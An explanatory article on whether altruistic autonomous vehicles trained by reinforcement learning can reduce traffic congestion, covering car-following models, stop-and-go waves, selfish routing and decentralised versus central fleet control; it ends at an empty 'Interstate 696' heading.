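# Altruistic autonomous vehicles among self-interested drivers: can they reduce congestion without central control?

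## How drivers who look after themselves create congestion

Traffic congestion is the slowing and queueing that occurs when a road carries more vehicles than can move freely. Some of it is unavoidable. If 3,000 cars an hour head for a bridge that can carry 2,000, a queue will form however well people drive. But drivers also lose time unnecessarily, because each makes decisions with their own trip in mind and experiences only part of the delay those decisions cause. Traffic researchers call such drivers self-interested, meaning only that they minimise their own travel time or maximise their own speed.

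An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software chooses its speed, lane or route. Some researchers hope that in mixed traffic, where AVs share the road with human drivers, a minority of altruistic AVs could recover some of the time lost to congestion. An altruistic AV's software is designed to improve travel for other people as well as for its own passengers. Whether this can work depends on the causes of the delay, much of which comes from how drivers follow the car ahead and choose a route.

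### Following the car ahead

A driver who cannot overtake has one decision to make, over and over: how fast to go, given the car in front. The gap is the distance from the driver's front bumper to the rear bumper ahead. Headway is the same spacing in seconds, the time that the car needs at its current speed to cover the gap. (Some authors measure from front bumper to front bumper, which adds a car length.)

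A car-following model is a formula that turns what a driver sees ahead into an acceleration. One of the best known is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), used to reproduce jams on German motorways:

acceleration = a × [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (G/s)² ]

G = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s the actual gap and G the gap the driver wants. The 1 in the bracket represents the driver's urge to speed up, and a is the strongest acceleration the driver uses. The next term cancels that urge as v approaches v₀, and the exponent δ, set to 4 in the original model, controls how late the driver eases off. The last term represents braking. It grows with the square of G/s, so it is four times as large at half the desired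 gap as it is at the desired gap.

The desired gap G has three parts. The first, s₀, is the distance drivers leave between bumpers at a standstill, about 2 metres. The second, vT, is the distance the car travels in the safe headway of T seconds. The third depends on Δv, the rate at which the car is closing on the one ahead, and on b, the deceleration the driver finds comfortable. Treiber and colleagues used T = 1.6 seconds, a = 0.73 and b = 1.67 metres per second squared, and v₀ = 120 km/h.

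With these values, a car following steadily at 60 km/h keeps a gap of just under 30 metres. If the car ahead suddenly slows by 18 km/h, the closing term adds almost 38 metres to the follower's desired gap, the brake term jumps from about 0.9 to 5, and the follower brakes at about 3 metres per second squared, nearly twice the comfortable rate. This reaction is prudent, but the formula doesn't account for the cars behind, which also have to respond to the braking.

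One tap on the brake turns into a jam because drivers react late. *Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times* (2021) simulates seven cars in a line. When the first car slows a little, the second driver notices late. By then the gap has shrunk, and to restore it the second car must go slower than the first. The third driver therefore faces a larger slowdown, also reacts late, and has to brake even more. The seventh car gets so close to the sixth that it has to stop, and the cars behind it then stop and start in turn. This produces a stop-and-go wave, a band of braking and accelerating that travels backwards through dense traffic as the cars themselves move forwards.

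The Intelligent Driver Model does not include reaction time, but it still produces the same waves because a car with limited acceleration takes time to reach its driver's desired speed. Treiber and colleagues found that traffic in the model becomes less stable when drivers accelerate more gently, keep shorter headways, or brake later and harder.

Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it travels from front to back, and string unstable if it can grow. Lines of human drivers are often unstable. In *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) sent 25 cars down a 3.2 km stretch of suburban road in Hefei, China. The leader held a constant speed, and everyone else drove as they normally would, without overtaking. Swings in speed grew along the line and exceeded 20 km/h near the rear. When the leader drove at about 15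 km/h, some of the rear cars sometimes stopped.

### A jam without a cause

In 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment in which no car led the others. They put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round, with no junctions, hills or lane closures, and asked the drivers to hold 30 km/h, according to the press release *An accident?* (2008). The cars began evenly spaced, but small differences in speed grew, and a stable jam formed after about five minutes (Sugiyama, 2014, *Jam formation and collective motions of self-driven particles*). The jam moved backwards round the track at about 20 km/h, the same speed as jams on Japanese motorways.

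Later experiments have reproduced the result. Members of Sugiyama's group ran a larger version on the floor of a baseball stadium, where Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, varied the number of cars on a 314-metre circle from 10 to 40. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars and could jam with 28 or more. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, rebuilt the ring in Arizona to find out whether one automated car could calm the traffic. Waves appeared in every experiment while humans drove all the cars.

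On the first of the stadium experiment's two days, adding cars did not make speeds fluctuate more. The researchers attributed this to the extreme caution of their student drivers, who seemed not to reach the speed they wanted, and left most of that day's data out of the analysis, which was reasonable for their purpose. Although the two days were not a controlled comparison, they suggest that whether the same number of cars on the same circle jams may depend on how people drive.

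Jams can form without a bottleneck, as they do on the ring. This contradicts the view of some traffic engineers that every jam has a bottleneck somewhere, whether or not anyone has found it. On real motorways, however, Treiber and colleagues note that most breakdowns begin just upstream of a bottleneck such as a ramp, a lane closure or a hill. Most likely, the bottleneck usually causes the initial disturbance and the drivers' reactions amplify it.

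On a busy motorway, this amplification happens all the time. In *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2024) used roadside cameras along 6.75 km of Interstate 24 in Tennessee and counted a wave wherever a connected patch of traffic fell below 15 mph. They found 61 waves in one lane on 22 November 2022 and 105 in the same lane a week later, when traffic was slower. Most waves that travelled more than half a mile moved backwards at 10 to 13 mph (16 to 21 km/h), close to the speed of the wave on the ring.

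### How much traffic a lane can carry

Flow is the number of vehicles per hour that pass a point, and it equals density (vehicles per kilometre) times speed. While a lane is fairly empty, more cars simply mean more flow. Past a certain density, drivers slow down to keep a safe headway, and the loss of speed outweighs the gain in numbers. A plot of flow against density therefore rises and then falls. In the simplest version it is a triangle, and the Intelligent Driver Model gives exactly that shape when δ is very large:

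flow = the smaller of v₀ρ and [1 − ρ(l + s₀)]/T

Here ρ is density and l is the length of a car. With 5-metre cars and the values above, the formula gives these figures for one lane:

| Density (cars per km) | Speed (km/h) | Flow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 16.6 | 120 | 1,990 |
| 30 | 59 | 1,780 |
| 50 | 29 | 1,460 |
| 100 | 7 | 680 |
| 143 | 0 | 0 |

The peak, at 16.6 cars per kilometre, is the critical density of this idealised lane. Tadaki and colleagues, who use the term for the density at which free flow gives way to jams, put the critical density of a Japanese expressway at about 25 cars per kilometre, which implies headways nearer one second than 1.6. In the stadium, where cars moved at a third of expressway speed and needed less room, it was between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. Near that density, with 28 to 30 cars on the same circle, traffic sometimes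 flowed freely and sometimes jammed.

The falling side of the triangle also explains the speed of the waves. When a queue dissolves, each driver pulls away about T seconds after the one in front, from a position l + s₀ metres further back. The point where cars start to move therefore travels backwards 7 metres every 1.6 seconds, or just under 16 km/h. Treiber and colleagues give about 15 km/h as the typical speed of real stop-and-go waves.

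Waves reduce traffic flow as well as comfort. Cars pulling out of a jam accelerate gently and leave longer gaps than cars that never had to stop, so fewer get through per hour. Treiber and colleagues cite a typical loss of about 20 per cent once traffic has broken down. This is why so much AV research measures outflow, the number of vehicles per hour leaving a section of road.

A shorter headway T raises the peak of the triangle because more cars fit on the road at a given speed, but it also makes the traffic less stable and so more likely to drop below that peak. A driver who closes up to the car ahead gains a few metres, but any wave that follows slows the drivers behind.

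### Choosing a route

Drivers also slow each other down by choosing the same road. Suppose a road carrying a flow f takes t(f) hours to drive. A user equilibrium is a state in which no driver can shorten their own trip by changing route, so all the routes in use between the same two places take equally long. The system optimum is the assignment of vehicles to routes that minimizes total travel time. The two usually differ because a driver who joins a road considers t(f) but ignores the delay they add for everyone else on it.

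Marginal social cost counts both. It is the vehicle's own travel time plus the delay that it adds to everyone else:

t(f) + f t'(f)

The derivative t'(f) is the time that one more vehicle adds to each user's trip, and f is the number of users delayed. The marginal social cost, t(f) + f t'(f), is the rate at which total travel time, f t(f), grows with flow. At the system optimum, all routes in use have the same marginal social cost, whereas at the user equilibrium they have the same travel time. If a road authority charged each driver a toll worth f t'(f), self-interested drivers would therefore settle at the system optimum. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) reviews this result before turning to traffic in which only some vehicles take into account the delay they cause.

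The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Two roads join the same two towns. The first is long and wide and always takes 1 hour. The second is short and narrow, and takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Since x cannot exceed 1, the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so self-interested drivers all take it. Then x = 1, and everyone spends an hour on the narrow road while the wide one is empty.

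If only a fraction x take the narrow road, the average trip lasts

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

which is smallest at x = ½, where it equals 0.75 hours. Marginal social cost leads to the same place: on the narrow road it is x + x = 2x, on the wide road it is 1, and the two are equal when x = ½.

If 1,000 drivers are all on the narrow road and one moves to the wide road, that driver's trip still takes an hour, but the other 999 each save 3.6 seconds, or about an hour in total. A self-interested driver has no reason to make this move because it doesn't shorten their own trip. Each later mover gives up a shorter trip on the narrow road. Once 500 drivers have switched, they spend an hour on the wide road while the rest take 30 minutes, and any one of the 500 could save almost half an hour by going back. This optimal split cannot last among self-interested drivers unless somebody assigns the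 routes, charges for the narrow road, or supplies vehicles that will take the wide road despite the longer trip.

Self-interest thus makes travel time here a third longer than necessary, 1 hour instead of 0.75. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that this is the worst possible result when travel time on every road is a linear function of its traffic. Total travel time at the user equilibrium is then at most 4/3 of the optimum, whatever the shape of the network. Pigou's two roads reach this bound, as Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) point out in *Transportation Network Analysis*. So does a network devised by the mathematician Dietrich Braess, in which opening an extra road makes every trip longer.

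A given city may be well below this bound. But the bound assumes that travel time rises linearly with traffic, and real roads tend to slow gradually at first and then steeply. If the narrow road took x⁴ hours, the user equilibrium would still average 1 hour, but the optimum would fall to about 0.47, so self-interest would more than double the total. Roughgarden and Tardos show that no finite bound exists if travel times can increase with traffic in any way. They also prove that self-interested drivers never spend more time in total than twice as many drivers would under the best possible routing.

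This assumes that drivers know how long each route takes and that traffic has settled into a steady pattern. Rush-hour commuters come close to meeting these conditions, and drivers with navigation apps may come closer. The equilibrium describes traffic less accurately on a holiday weekend or in the hour after an accident.

### What an AV can change, and how it learns

An AV that controls its own speed can keep a gap that absorbs a wave instead of passing it on. One that controls its lane can avoid cutting into a small gap and forcing the driver behind to brake; Stern and colleagues list lane changes among the common triggers of waves. One that controls its route can take the wide road. Few studies give the software all three choices, so it matters which ones the AV has in each.

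Automation alone does not fix this. Many ordinary vehicles already have adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set headway to the car in front. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers and concluded that all seven were string unstable, meaning that a slowdown grows as it passes back along a line of cars. They then put seven cars of one model in a line behind a lead car. A slowdown of 6 mph at the front grew to 25 mph by the rear, where the last car's system switched itself off. The software therefore needs a goal that accounts for more than the car ahead, and a way to work out how to achieve it.

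Many researchers use reinforcement learning to train AVs, a method in which software improves through trial and error. Several times a second, the AV receives an observation, a set of numbers such as its own speed, the gap ahead and the speeds of its neighbours. It then takes an action, such as accelerating or changing lane, and the designer's formula scores the outcome with a single number, the reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights or more. During training, the AV drives through the same kind of situation repeatedly while an algorithm shifts the weights towards actions that led to high reward. The algorithm typically maximises a sum over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Later rewards count for almost as much as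 immediate ones, so training can produce a policy that takes a small loss now, such as a longer gap, for smoother traffic half a minute later.

A self-interested AV and an altruistic one differ only in the reward used to train them. The algorithm, observations and actions are the same, but the first is rewarded for its own speed and the second for the average speed of all the vehicles around it.

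The trial and error takes place in a simulator because a policy drives terribly early in its training. The simulated human drivers follow a formula, often the Intelligent Driver Model or a close relative, which can misrepresent how traffic waves grow. When Jiang and colleagues simulated their 25-car line with four standard models, including the Intelligent Driver Model, the swings in speed grew faster and faster towards the rear, whereas on the road in Hefei the growth slowed. They got a much better match by letting each simulated driver's preferred headway drift randomly between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds. A policy trained only with fixed-headway drivers is therefore trained on waves that build up differently from real ones.

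## The case for altruistic vehicles that act on local sensing

An AV's designers choose its goal, so it can give up a few seconds where a self-interested driver would not. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021), a study from the University of Texas at Austin and General Motors, assumes that AVs share the goal of reducing congestion while human drivers try to shorten their own trips. An AV might, for example, slow down smoothly before an on-ramp to let another car in. The cars behind it then do the same, and nobody brakes hard enough to start a stop-and-go wave.

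Cui and colleagues also want each AV to manage this on its own. Many new cars already have cameras and radar, but nobody knows if or when the radio links that would let AVs coordinate will become standard. Acting alone also keeps the problem small. If each AV had only three accelerations to choose from, an AV deciding for itself would face three options at every step, while a controller in charge of 30 AVs would face 3³⁰ combinations, or about 200 trillion. The question is whether one AV can tell from its own surroundings when slowing down will help.

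### A decision process with many drivers

Researchers usually set this problem out as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, someone acts, the world responds, and the response depends only on the present situation and the action. The process is partially observable if the decision-maker sees only part of the situation, and decentralised if several decision-makers each act on the part they see. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, who study a merging bottleneck, describe the process with seven elements:

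(N, S, A, O, R, P, γ)

- N is the set of AVs. It leaves out human drivers, because the software cannot tell them what to do.
- S is the set of possible states. A state is a full description of the traffic at one moment, including the position and speed of every vehicle.
- A is the set of joint actions. A joint action contains one choice for each AV, such as an acceleration.
- O is the set of joint observations. Each AV's observation holds the few parts of the state that it can detect.
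- R is the reward for each step.
- P gives the probability of every possible next state, given the present state and the joint action. Human drivers enter the problem here, through the formulas that move them in the simulator.
- γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

A policy π(a | o) gives the probability of each action a after an observation o. Cui and colleagues use nearly the same set-up, except that their runs stop after 2,000 half-second steps, their objective has no discount, and each AV receives its own reward.

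Besides having limited sight, these AVs are difficult to train. Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* that 20 steps or more can pass between an AV's decision to enter a bottleneck and any effect on the number of vehicles leaving it. Even then, the count does not show which AV caused the effect. Each AV's surroundings also keep changing during training because the other AVs are changing their behaviour too.

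One common remedy is to train AVs centrally, using information about the whole system, and then have them drive on local information. Liu and colleagues train a policy alongside a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the whole state. Actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more likely. After training, the AVs drive without the critic, but their policy still uses what nearby AVs decided a moment earlier, which presumably requires some communication.

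### What each AV observes and what it earns

The AVs of Cui and colleagues need no link to one another. Each one observes:

- its own speed;
- the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap to it;
- the speed of the vehicle behind and the gap to it;
- its distance from the next junction;
- the speed of the next car due to merge, and that car's distance from the junction;
- the average speed of the vehicles between the AV and the junction.

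Cameras, radar and a map can supply the first four items. The last two are harder to call local. An AV several hundred metres from the ramp may not see the car about to merge, and it cannot measure the speed of every vehicle between them. A navigation service might provide a good estimate, but the AV would then depend on information from other vehicles or roadside sensors. Cui and colleagues report the highest outflows for AVs acting alone when the AVs use all six items.

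Every AV runs its own copy of the same policy. The policy uses one AV's observations to choose that AV's acceleration, so it runs unchanged with any number of AVs on the road. Sharing a policy also speeds up training, because every AV's experience updates the same network.

At each step on the road, an AV earns

r = −η₁ + η₂ × (average speed of all vehicles ÷ maximum speed)

and when it leaves the road it earns a one-off bonus, usually 20. The time penalty η₁ stands for the AV's own interest in finishing its trip, η₂ is the weight on everyone's speed, and the two add up to 1. The highest outflow came with η₁ = 0.8 and η₂ = 0.2. The altruistic AV in this study thus gives only a fifth of the weight to traffic as a whole, and AVs that gave it none came close to the same outflow.

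With these weights, the AV receives a penalty of 0.8 per step if all traffic is at a standstill and 0.6 if everyone is moving at the maximum speed. The penalty is therefore between 1.2 and 1.6 per second on the road, and the exit bonus offsets roughly 12 to 17 seconds of travel.

The bonus is there because an AV stops earning once it leaves. If the reward on the road is positive, this gives the AV a reason to stay. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the trap with two AVs at the entrance to a bottleneck, each of which can go or wait. The reward is the number of vehicles that get through: two if one AV goes, one if both go and cause congestion, and none if both wait. But an AV that goes alone has left by the time the reward arrives, and so earns nothing. The table gives the first AV's reward, then the second's:

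| | Second AV goes | Second AV waits |
|---|---|---|
| First AV goes | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| First AV waits | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

Waiting earns an AV at least as much reward as going, whatever the other AV does. Training can therefore end with both AVs waiting forever, even though they share a socially useful goal. Vinitsky and colleagues avoid this by sending every vehicle that leaves back to the start of the road during training, so that no AV's rewards end early. They do not do this when testing the policy.

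### Keeping a merge moving

Cui and colleagues simulate a single-lane road that runs 600 metres to a merge with a 200-metre ramp, then another 100 metres beyond it. Each hour, 2,000 vehicles head for the main road and 200 for the ramp. One in ten vehicles on the main road is an AV, and the AVs arrive at even intervals. All the ramp vehicles have human drivers. The simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model with a gap of at least one second.

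An AV that slows early affects how hard the drivers behind it have to brake. Suppose traffic on the main road is moving at 16 metres per second (58 km/h) and a car joins from the ramp at 8 metres per second. A driver who reacts when the new car is 12 metres ahead has to brake at about 2.7 metres per second squared to avoid hitting it. An AV that starts to slow 100 metres away has to brake at only 0.32.

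The next driver's speed might lag a second and a half behind that of the vehicle in front. Behind the late-braking driver, the next driver is soon closing at 4 metres per second. In the Intelligent Driver Model, with the values given earlier for German motorways, that adds 29 metres to the driver's desired gap, roughly doubling it. The driver brakes hard, which causes a larger slowdown in the traffic behind. Behind the AV, the closing speed is about half a metre per second and the desired gap grows by 3.5 metres, so the driver only needs to ease off.

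Everyone behind the AV loses a little time early on. In return, fewer cars have to stop at the merge, so more get through per hour.

In the simulation this made a large difference. The table compares human traffic with the best local policy, and adds an AV fleet that a central controller trained only to raise average speed:

| | Vehicles entering per hour | Outflow (vehicles per hour) | Average speed (km/h) |
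|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 1,725 | 1,558 | 26 |
| AVs with local policy, weight of 0.2 on all traffic | 1,857 | 1,797 | 58 |
| AVs under central control, rewarded for average speed only | 1,408 | 1,379 | 70 |

Outflow rose by 15 per cent and average speed more than doubled. With human drivers only, about 46 more vehicles had entered than left by the end of the 17-minute run. With the AVs, the difference was about 17. An AV entered roughly every 19 seconds and took 44 seconds to cover the 700 metres at 58 km/h, so usually only two or three were on the road at once.

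The last row shows why Cui and colleagues judge success by outflow. The AVs in that row produced the fastest traffic but the lowest outflow. This can happen because average speed leaves out vehicles still waiting to enter, so a policy can raise it by holding new arrivals back until the cars already on the road have room to accelerate. Outflow is harder to manipulate because vehicles must enter before they can leave.

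To get the figure of 1,797 vehicles an hour, Cui and colleagues chose the training run with the highest reward out of three and tested it in 100 simulations, which gave a margin of about 7 vehicles an hour either way. That margin covers chance variation in when vehicles arrive but not variation between training runs, and they report that performance varied a great deal during training. A manufacturer could also train several policies and install the best, so choosing the best run does not undermine the main result, but it makes differences of 10 or 20 vehicles an hour between policies hard to interpret.

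### Training for traffic that varies

The AVs in this test drove with the same road, flow and spacing that they had trained on, but conditions in real traffic vary. In *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (2021, revised 2023), a follow-up from the same two institutions, Zhang and colleagues looked for a policy that would also work in traffic it had not trained on. They compared policies from 30 training conditions. The one that generalised best had trained with a 30 per cent AV share and AVs at random positions in the traffic.

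These conditions probably worked well because they are so varied. At a 30 per cent share with random placement, two or three human drivers follow each AV on average. But 30 per cent of the time the next vehicle is another AV, and about 3 per cent of the time at least ten humans separate one AV from the next. With a 10 per cent share and even intervals, exactly nine humans follow every AV, so the policy is trained on only that spacing. With a share close to 100 per cent, its training includes very few human drivers. A 30 per cent share also provides three times as much experience per simulated hour as a 10 per cent share, because three times as many AVs are driving.

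Zhang and colleagues found that outflow rose even when AVs made up only 1 per cent of traffic. On a road with 2,000 vehicles an hour, that is one AV every three minutes. In free-flowing traffic, the merge road described above would have no AV on it most of the time, but an AV may not need to be there constantly. Near the critical density, traffic can either flow or jam, as it did in the Japanese stadium experiment, so an AV that clears a jam might leave free-flowing traffic behind it for a while.

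In another test, on a two-lane road, average speed roughly doubled, so drivers spent about half as long on the road, but outflow rose by only about 4 per cent. Since flow equals density times speed, density must have fallen by almost half. Holding cars back at the entrance could explain the higher speed alone, but the rise in outflow makes that less likely. The gain in outflow may be small because human drivers can use the second lane to overtake an AV that slows down and fill the gap it has opened.

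### AVs as traffic lights

Before the merge study, Vinitsky and colleagues tested AVs on a harder road, a scaled-down model of the approach to the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge in which four lanes narrow to two and then to one. With only human drivers, this bottleneck can carry about 2,300 vehicles an hour. When more than 2,500 an hour arrive, it almost always jams and outflow drops to around 1,550. The jam lasts until arrivals have stayed low for a long time. Holding some vehicles back before the bottleneck therefore lets more through.

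Some cities use traffic lights to control when vehicles enter a bottleneck. In the simulation, AVs did this by waiting at the entrance and then leading in the human drivers queued behind them. All the AVs received the same reward, the number of vehicles that had just left the road, with no weight on an AV's own trip. Throughput rose by 20 per cent when AVs made up 5 per cent of vehicles and by 33 per cent when they made up 40 per cent. At the 40 per cent share, the AVs given the most information matched a traffic light that adjusts its timing to the number of vehicles in the bottleneck.

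That version relies only partly on local sensing. Each AV chose its own acceleration, but it also received the number of vehicles in the bottleneck and average speeds on several stretches of road, which would require cameras or detectors in the road surface to measure. Vinitsky and colleagues then removed this information and left the AVs with only their own radar. When AVs made up 10 per cent of vehicles, outflow fell by about 100 vehicles an hour but stayed well above the level with only human drivers. The AVs may have inferred conditions ahead from the movements of the cars they could detect, though the researchers could not establish how.

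The right waiting time depends on the share of vehicles that are AVs. At a 5 per cent share, an AV leads an average of 19 human drivers into the bottleneck, and at 40 per cent only one or two. A policy trained at a 10 per cent share was too cautious at 40 per cent. A policy trained on randomly varied shares let through about 1,850 vehicles an hour at every share tested. Varied training also helped in the work by Zhang and colleagues.

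Lane changes remain a weakness. The main results come from a simulation in which vehicles could not change lanes. When Vinitsky and colleagues allowed lane changes without retraining the AVs, outflow fell sharply at low AV shares because drivers moved in front of the AV that was holding them back. The simulator may exaggerate this effect, since its cars change lanes instantly. They suggest painting lines that forbid lane changes near the bottleneck. The lines would be cheap, but drivers would have to obey them.

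AVs can also coordinate traffic at an intersection without a traffic light. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, Yan and Wu (2021) simulated intersections without signals where all traffic went straight ahead. The AVs shared a reward of 1 for each vehicle that left the network and a penalty of 5 for each collision. Each AV observed the speeds and distances of a few vehicles on every approach. The reward had no term for taking turns, but the AVs learned to stop one stream while a group from the other crossed, and they let larger groups through from the busier road.

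With AV shares of 33 to 50 per cent, throughput nearly matched that of signals timed perfectly for a known, constant flow. At a 10 per cent share, only about three AVs might be in the network at once, too few to control the crossings. Performance on a pair of crossings also fell when the share rose above a third. Yan and Wu attribute this drop to the difficulty of training up to 30 AVs together, so it probably reflects the training method more than the traffic.

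A policy trained on two neighbouring crossings also worked on a grid of nine without further training. There it outperformed the signals and priority rules that Yan and Wu compared it with. However, they warn that one reward for the whole network becomes hard to learn from as the network grows, because each AV's contribution becomes hard to distinguish from that of other vehicles.

### Larger networks

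In *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested a local policy on a map of a real city. They simulated 14 intersections in Colorado Springs and switched off the signals at some of them. An AV within 30 metres of an intersection without signals chooses whether to stop or go. Its reward is the average waiting time of traffic in its own direction if it goes, and the negative of that amount if it stops, with 1 subtracted for a conflict with another vehicle. This avoids the problem of a network-wide reward, but it also narrows the altruism, because the AV gets no reward for helping cross traffic. When vehicles from conflicting directions arrive together, a fixed rule gives priority according to queue length and waiting time, so the learned policy does only part of the coordinating.

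The best result came with an 80 per cent AV share and eight intersections without signals. Average waiting time fell from 6.17 to 5.09 seconds, and the number of completed trips rose from 454 to 493 per 500 seconds. At a 50 per cent share, AVs cut the average wait slightly when they managed two intersections, but raised it to 7.92 seconds when they managed six.

The direction of traffic also matters. On the same network, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Origin-Destination Pattern Effects on Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, had AVs control two intersections and tested eight patterns of demand at four AV shares. In one pattern, for example, 70 per cent of trips ran north–south. In 28 of the 32 combinations, vehicles waited longer on average than with signals at every intersection. These figures support the conclusion that AVs can help under some patterns of demand but more often make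 waiting worse. Fan and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing this form of control as highly feasible when demand varies.

A reward with more terms gave better results. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, simulated 18 intersections in the same city with AV shares of 40 to 90 per cent. Each AV's reward again starts with the waiting time in its own queue, then subtracts 0.2 times the variance in queue length across all eight approaches. This discourages the AV from clearing its own road while another fills up. The AV is also penalised for moving off when vehicles on conflicting paths are about to enter.

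Islam and Li's policy cut average waiting time by 20 to 53 per cent compared with traffic signals and raised the number of completed trips by 11 to 20 per cent. But the signals were a weak baseline, because at least one approach had average waits above a minute for the whole 500 seconds of measurement, a problem that a competent engineer would probably correct. The comparison with an earlier learned policy that lacked the fairness term is more informative. Islam and Li's policy cut average waiting time by 11 to 40 per cent relative to that policy and shortened the periods in which one approach was stuck.

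The largest of these gains required a coordinator outside the AVs, which predicts which roads will run short of AVs and broadcasts a map that makes those roads more attractive. Each AV then decides whether to change route, and accepts a detour of at most 20 per cent. At a 90 per cent AV share, this rerouting reduced average waiting from 3.71 to 3.34 seconds. At 40 per cent, it raised waiting slightly, from 5.69 to 5.85 seconds, because sending scarce AVs to one intersection left others without any.

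Trial and error would be dangerous on a real road, so some work on motorway ramps has tried to avoid it. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (Liu, Xie and Xiong, 2026) trains the AVs on a fixed set of recordings. One network uses the AVs' observations to reconstruct the density and speed of traffic along the road. Its training penalises estimates that break the rules of traffic flow, such as the rule that vehicles cannot vanish between one stretch and the next. Seven other networks learn to predict what happens next, and the method trains the AVs' driving policy in this predicted traffic. Where the seven predictions differ, the recordings probably contain too few similar cases, so the method lowers the reward or ends the simulated run.

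The three researchers tested this on a model of a Chinese expressway with 2,500 vehicles an hour on the main road and 1,800 on the ramp. The AVs shared a reward for total traffic flow, minus a penalty for harsh acceleration and braking, and each drove using its own recent observations. With a 15 per cent AV share, average travel time fell 20 per cent, from 146 to 117 seconds. Ordinary trial-and-error training cut it to 108 seconds. More AVs helped further, but the gains levelled off at a share of about 30 to 35 per cent.

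The recordings in that study also came from a simulator. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), a survey Vinitsky co-wrote, warns that the simple driver models in popular simulators reproduce overall traffic patterns fairly well but are less able to capture how people adapt and how much their driving differs. This is a serious limitation for AVs that reduce congestion by influencing the people behind them. A simulated driver in a single lane will follow a slowing AV patiently every time, and the predicted gain depends on real drivers doing much the same.

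## The case for controlling the whole fleet from one place

Under centralised control, one computer receives information from every AV in a fleet and chooses an action for each. It can slow an AV early for a queue that the AV's own sensors cannot detect. It can also give different jobs to AVs in similar positions, which is hard when every AV runs the same policy independently.

In the earlier example of two AVs at a bottleneck, two vehicles get through if only one AV goes, one if both go, and none if both wait. If the AVs have the same policy and the same observations, nothing tells either of them which one should wait, and the best they can do is choose at random. If each goes with probability p, the expected number of vehicles that get through is

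2 × 2p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This peaks at 4/3 when p is 2/3. A central controller sends one AV and holds the other back, and gets 2 every time. On real roads, one AV is usually ahead of the other, so the two observe different things, which makes the central controller's advantage smaller.

A planner can also allow for how human drivers will react. This matters most in routing, because they soon fill any quick road that a fleet leaves free.

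### One neural network for all the AVs

Much of the early work on learning in mixed traffic used central control. *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2018) introduced standard test problems, including a merge that Cui and colleagues later adapted for their experiments.

In the central version of that merge, each AV reports five numbers: its own speed, plus the speeds of the vehicles ahead and behind and the gaps to them. The software scales these numbers and joins them into one long list:

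input = (five values from AV 1, five values from AV 2, …, five values from AV N)

A neural network turns the 5N inputs into N accelerations, one for each AV. Cui and colleagues set N at 5 for their small merge, so the network has 25 inputs and 5 outputs. When they rewarded it for outflow, 1,804 vehicles an hour left the road, about as many as when each AV acted on its own.

This controller receives data on at most three vehicles per AV, or about three in ten vehicles when AVs make up 10 per cent of traffic. The data still give it a rough picture of the road, since low speeds at the front of the fleet indicate slow traffic ahead for the AVs further back.

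The fixed size of the list is a problem because AVs keep entering and leaving. With three AVs on the road, the last ten inputs are zeros and the software discards two of the accelerations. With seven, two AVs get no instructions. Wright and Horowitz (2019), in *Attentional Policies for Cross-Context Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that discarding outputs also makes training harder, because the algorithm has to learn from the rewards alone that some of its outputs had no effect.

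Wright and Horowitz replaced the list with a policy that every AV runs for itself, using data from the other AVs. The policy averages these data, giving more weight to AVs whose data seem more relevant. An average works for any number of vehicles, so the policy needs no padding. It earned more reward than the fixed list on a merge with up to 5 AVs and on one with up to 17. Because these AVs share information but decide for themselves, some of the benefit of central control may come from the shared information.

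More AVs can even make the results of central control worse. One of the 2018 test problems has 14 vehicles on a figure-eight track. On the poster for that work, Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues list the average speeds that several learning algorithms reached. The average was 15 km/h with only human drivers. The best result was 30 km/h with one AV, 23 km/h with seven, and 22 km/h with all 14 vehicles automated. A controller for all 14 could in principle have matched the one-AV result by making the other 13 drive like people, so the drop reflects how hard it is to train a controller for many vehicles at once.

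### Interstate 696

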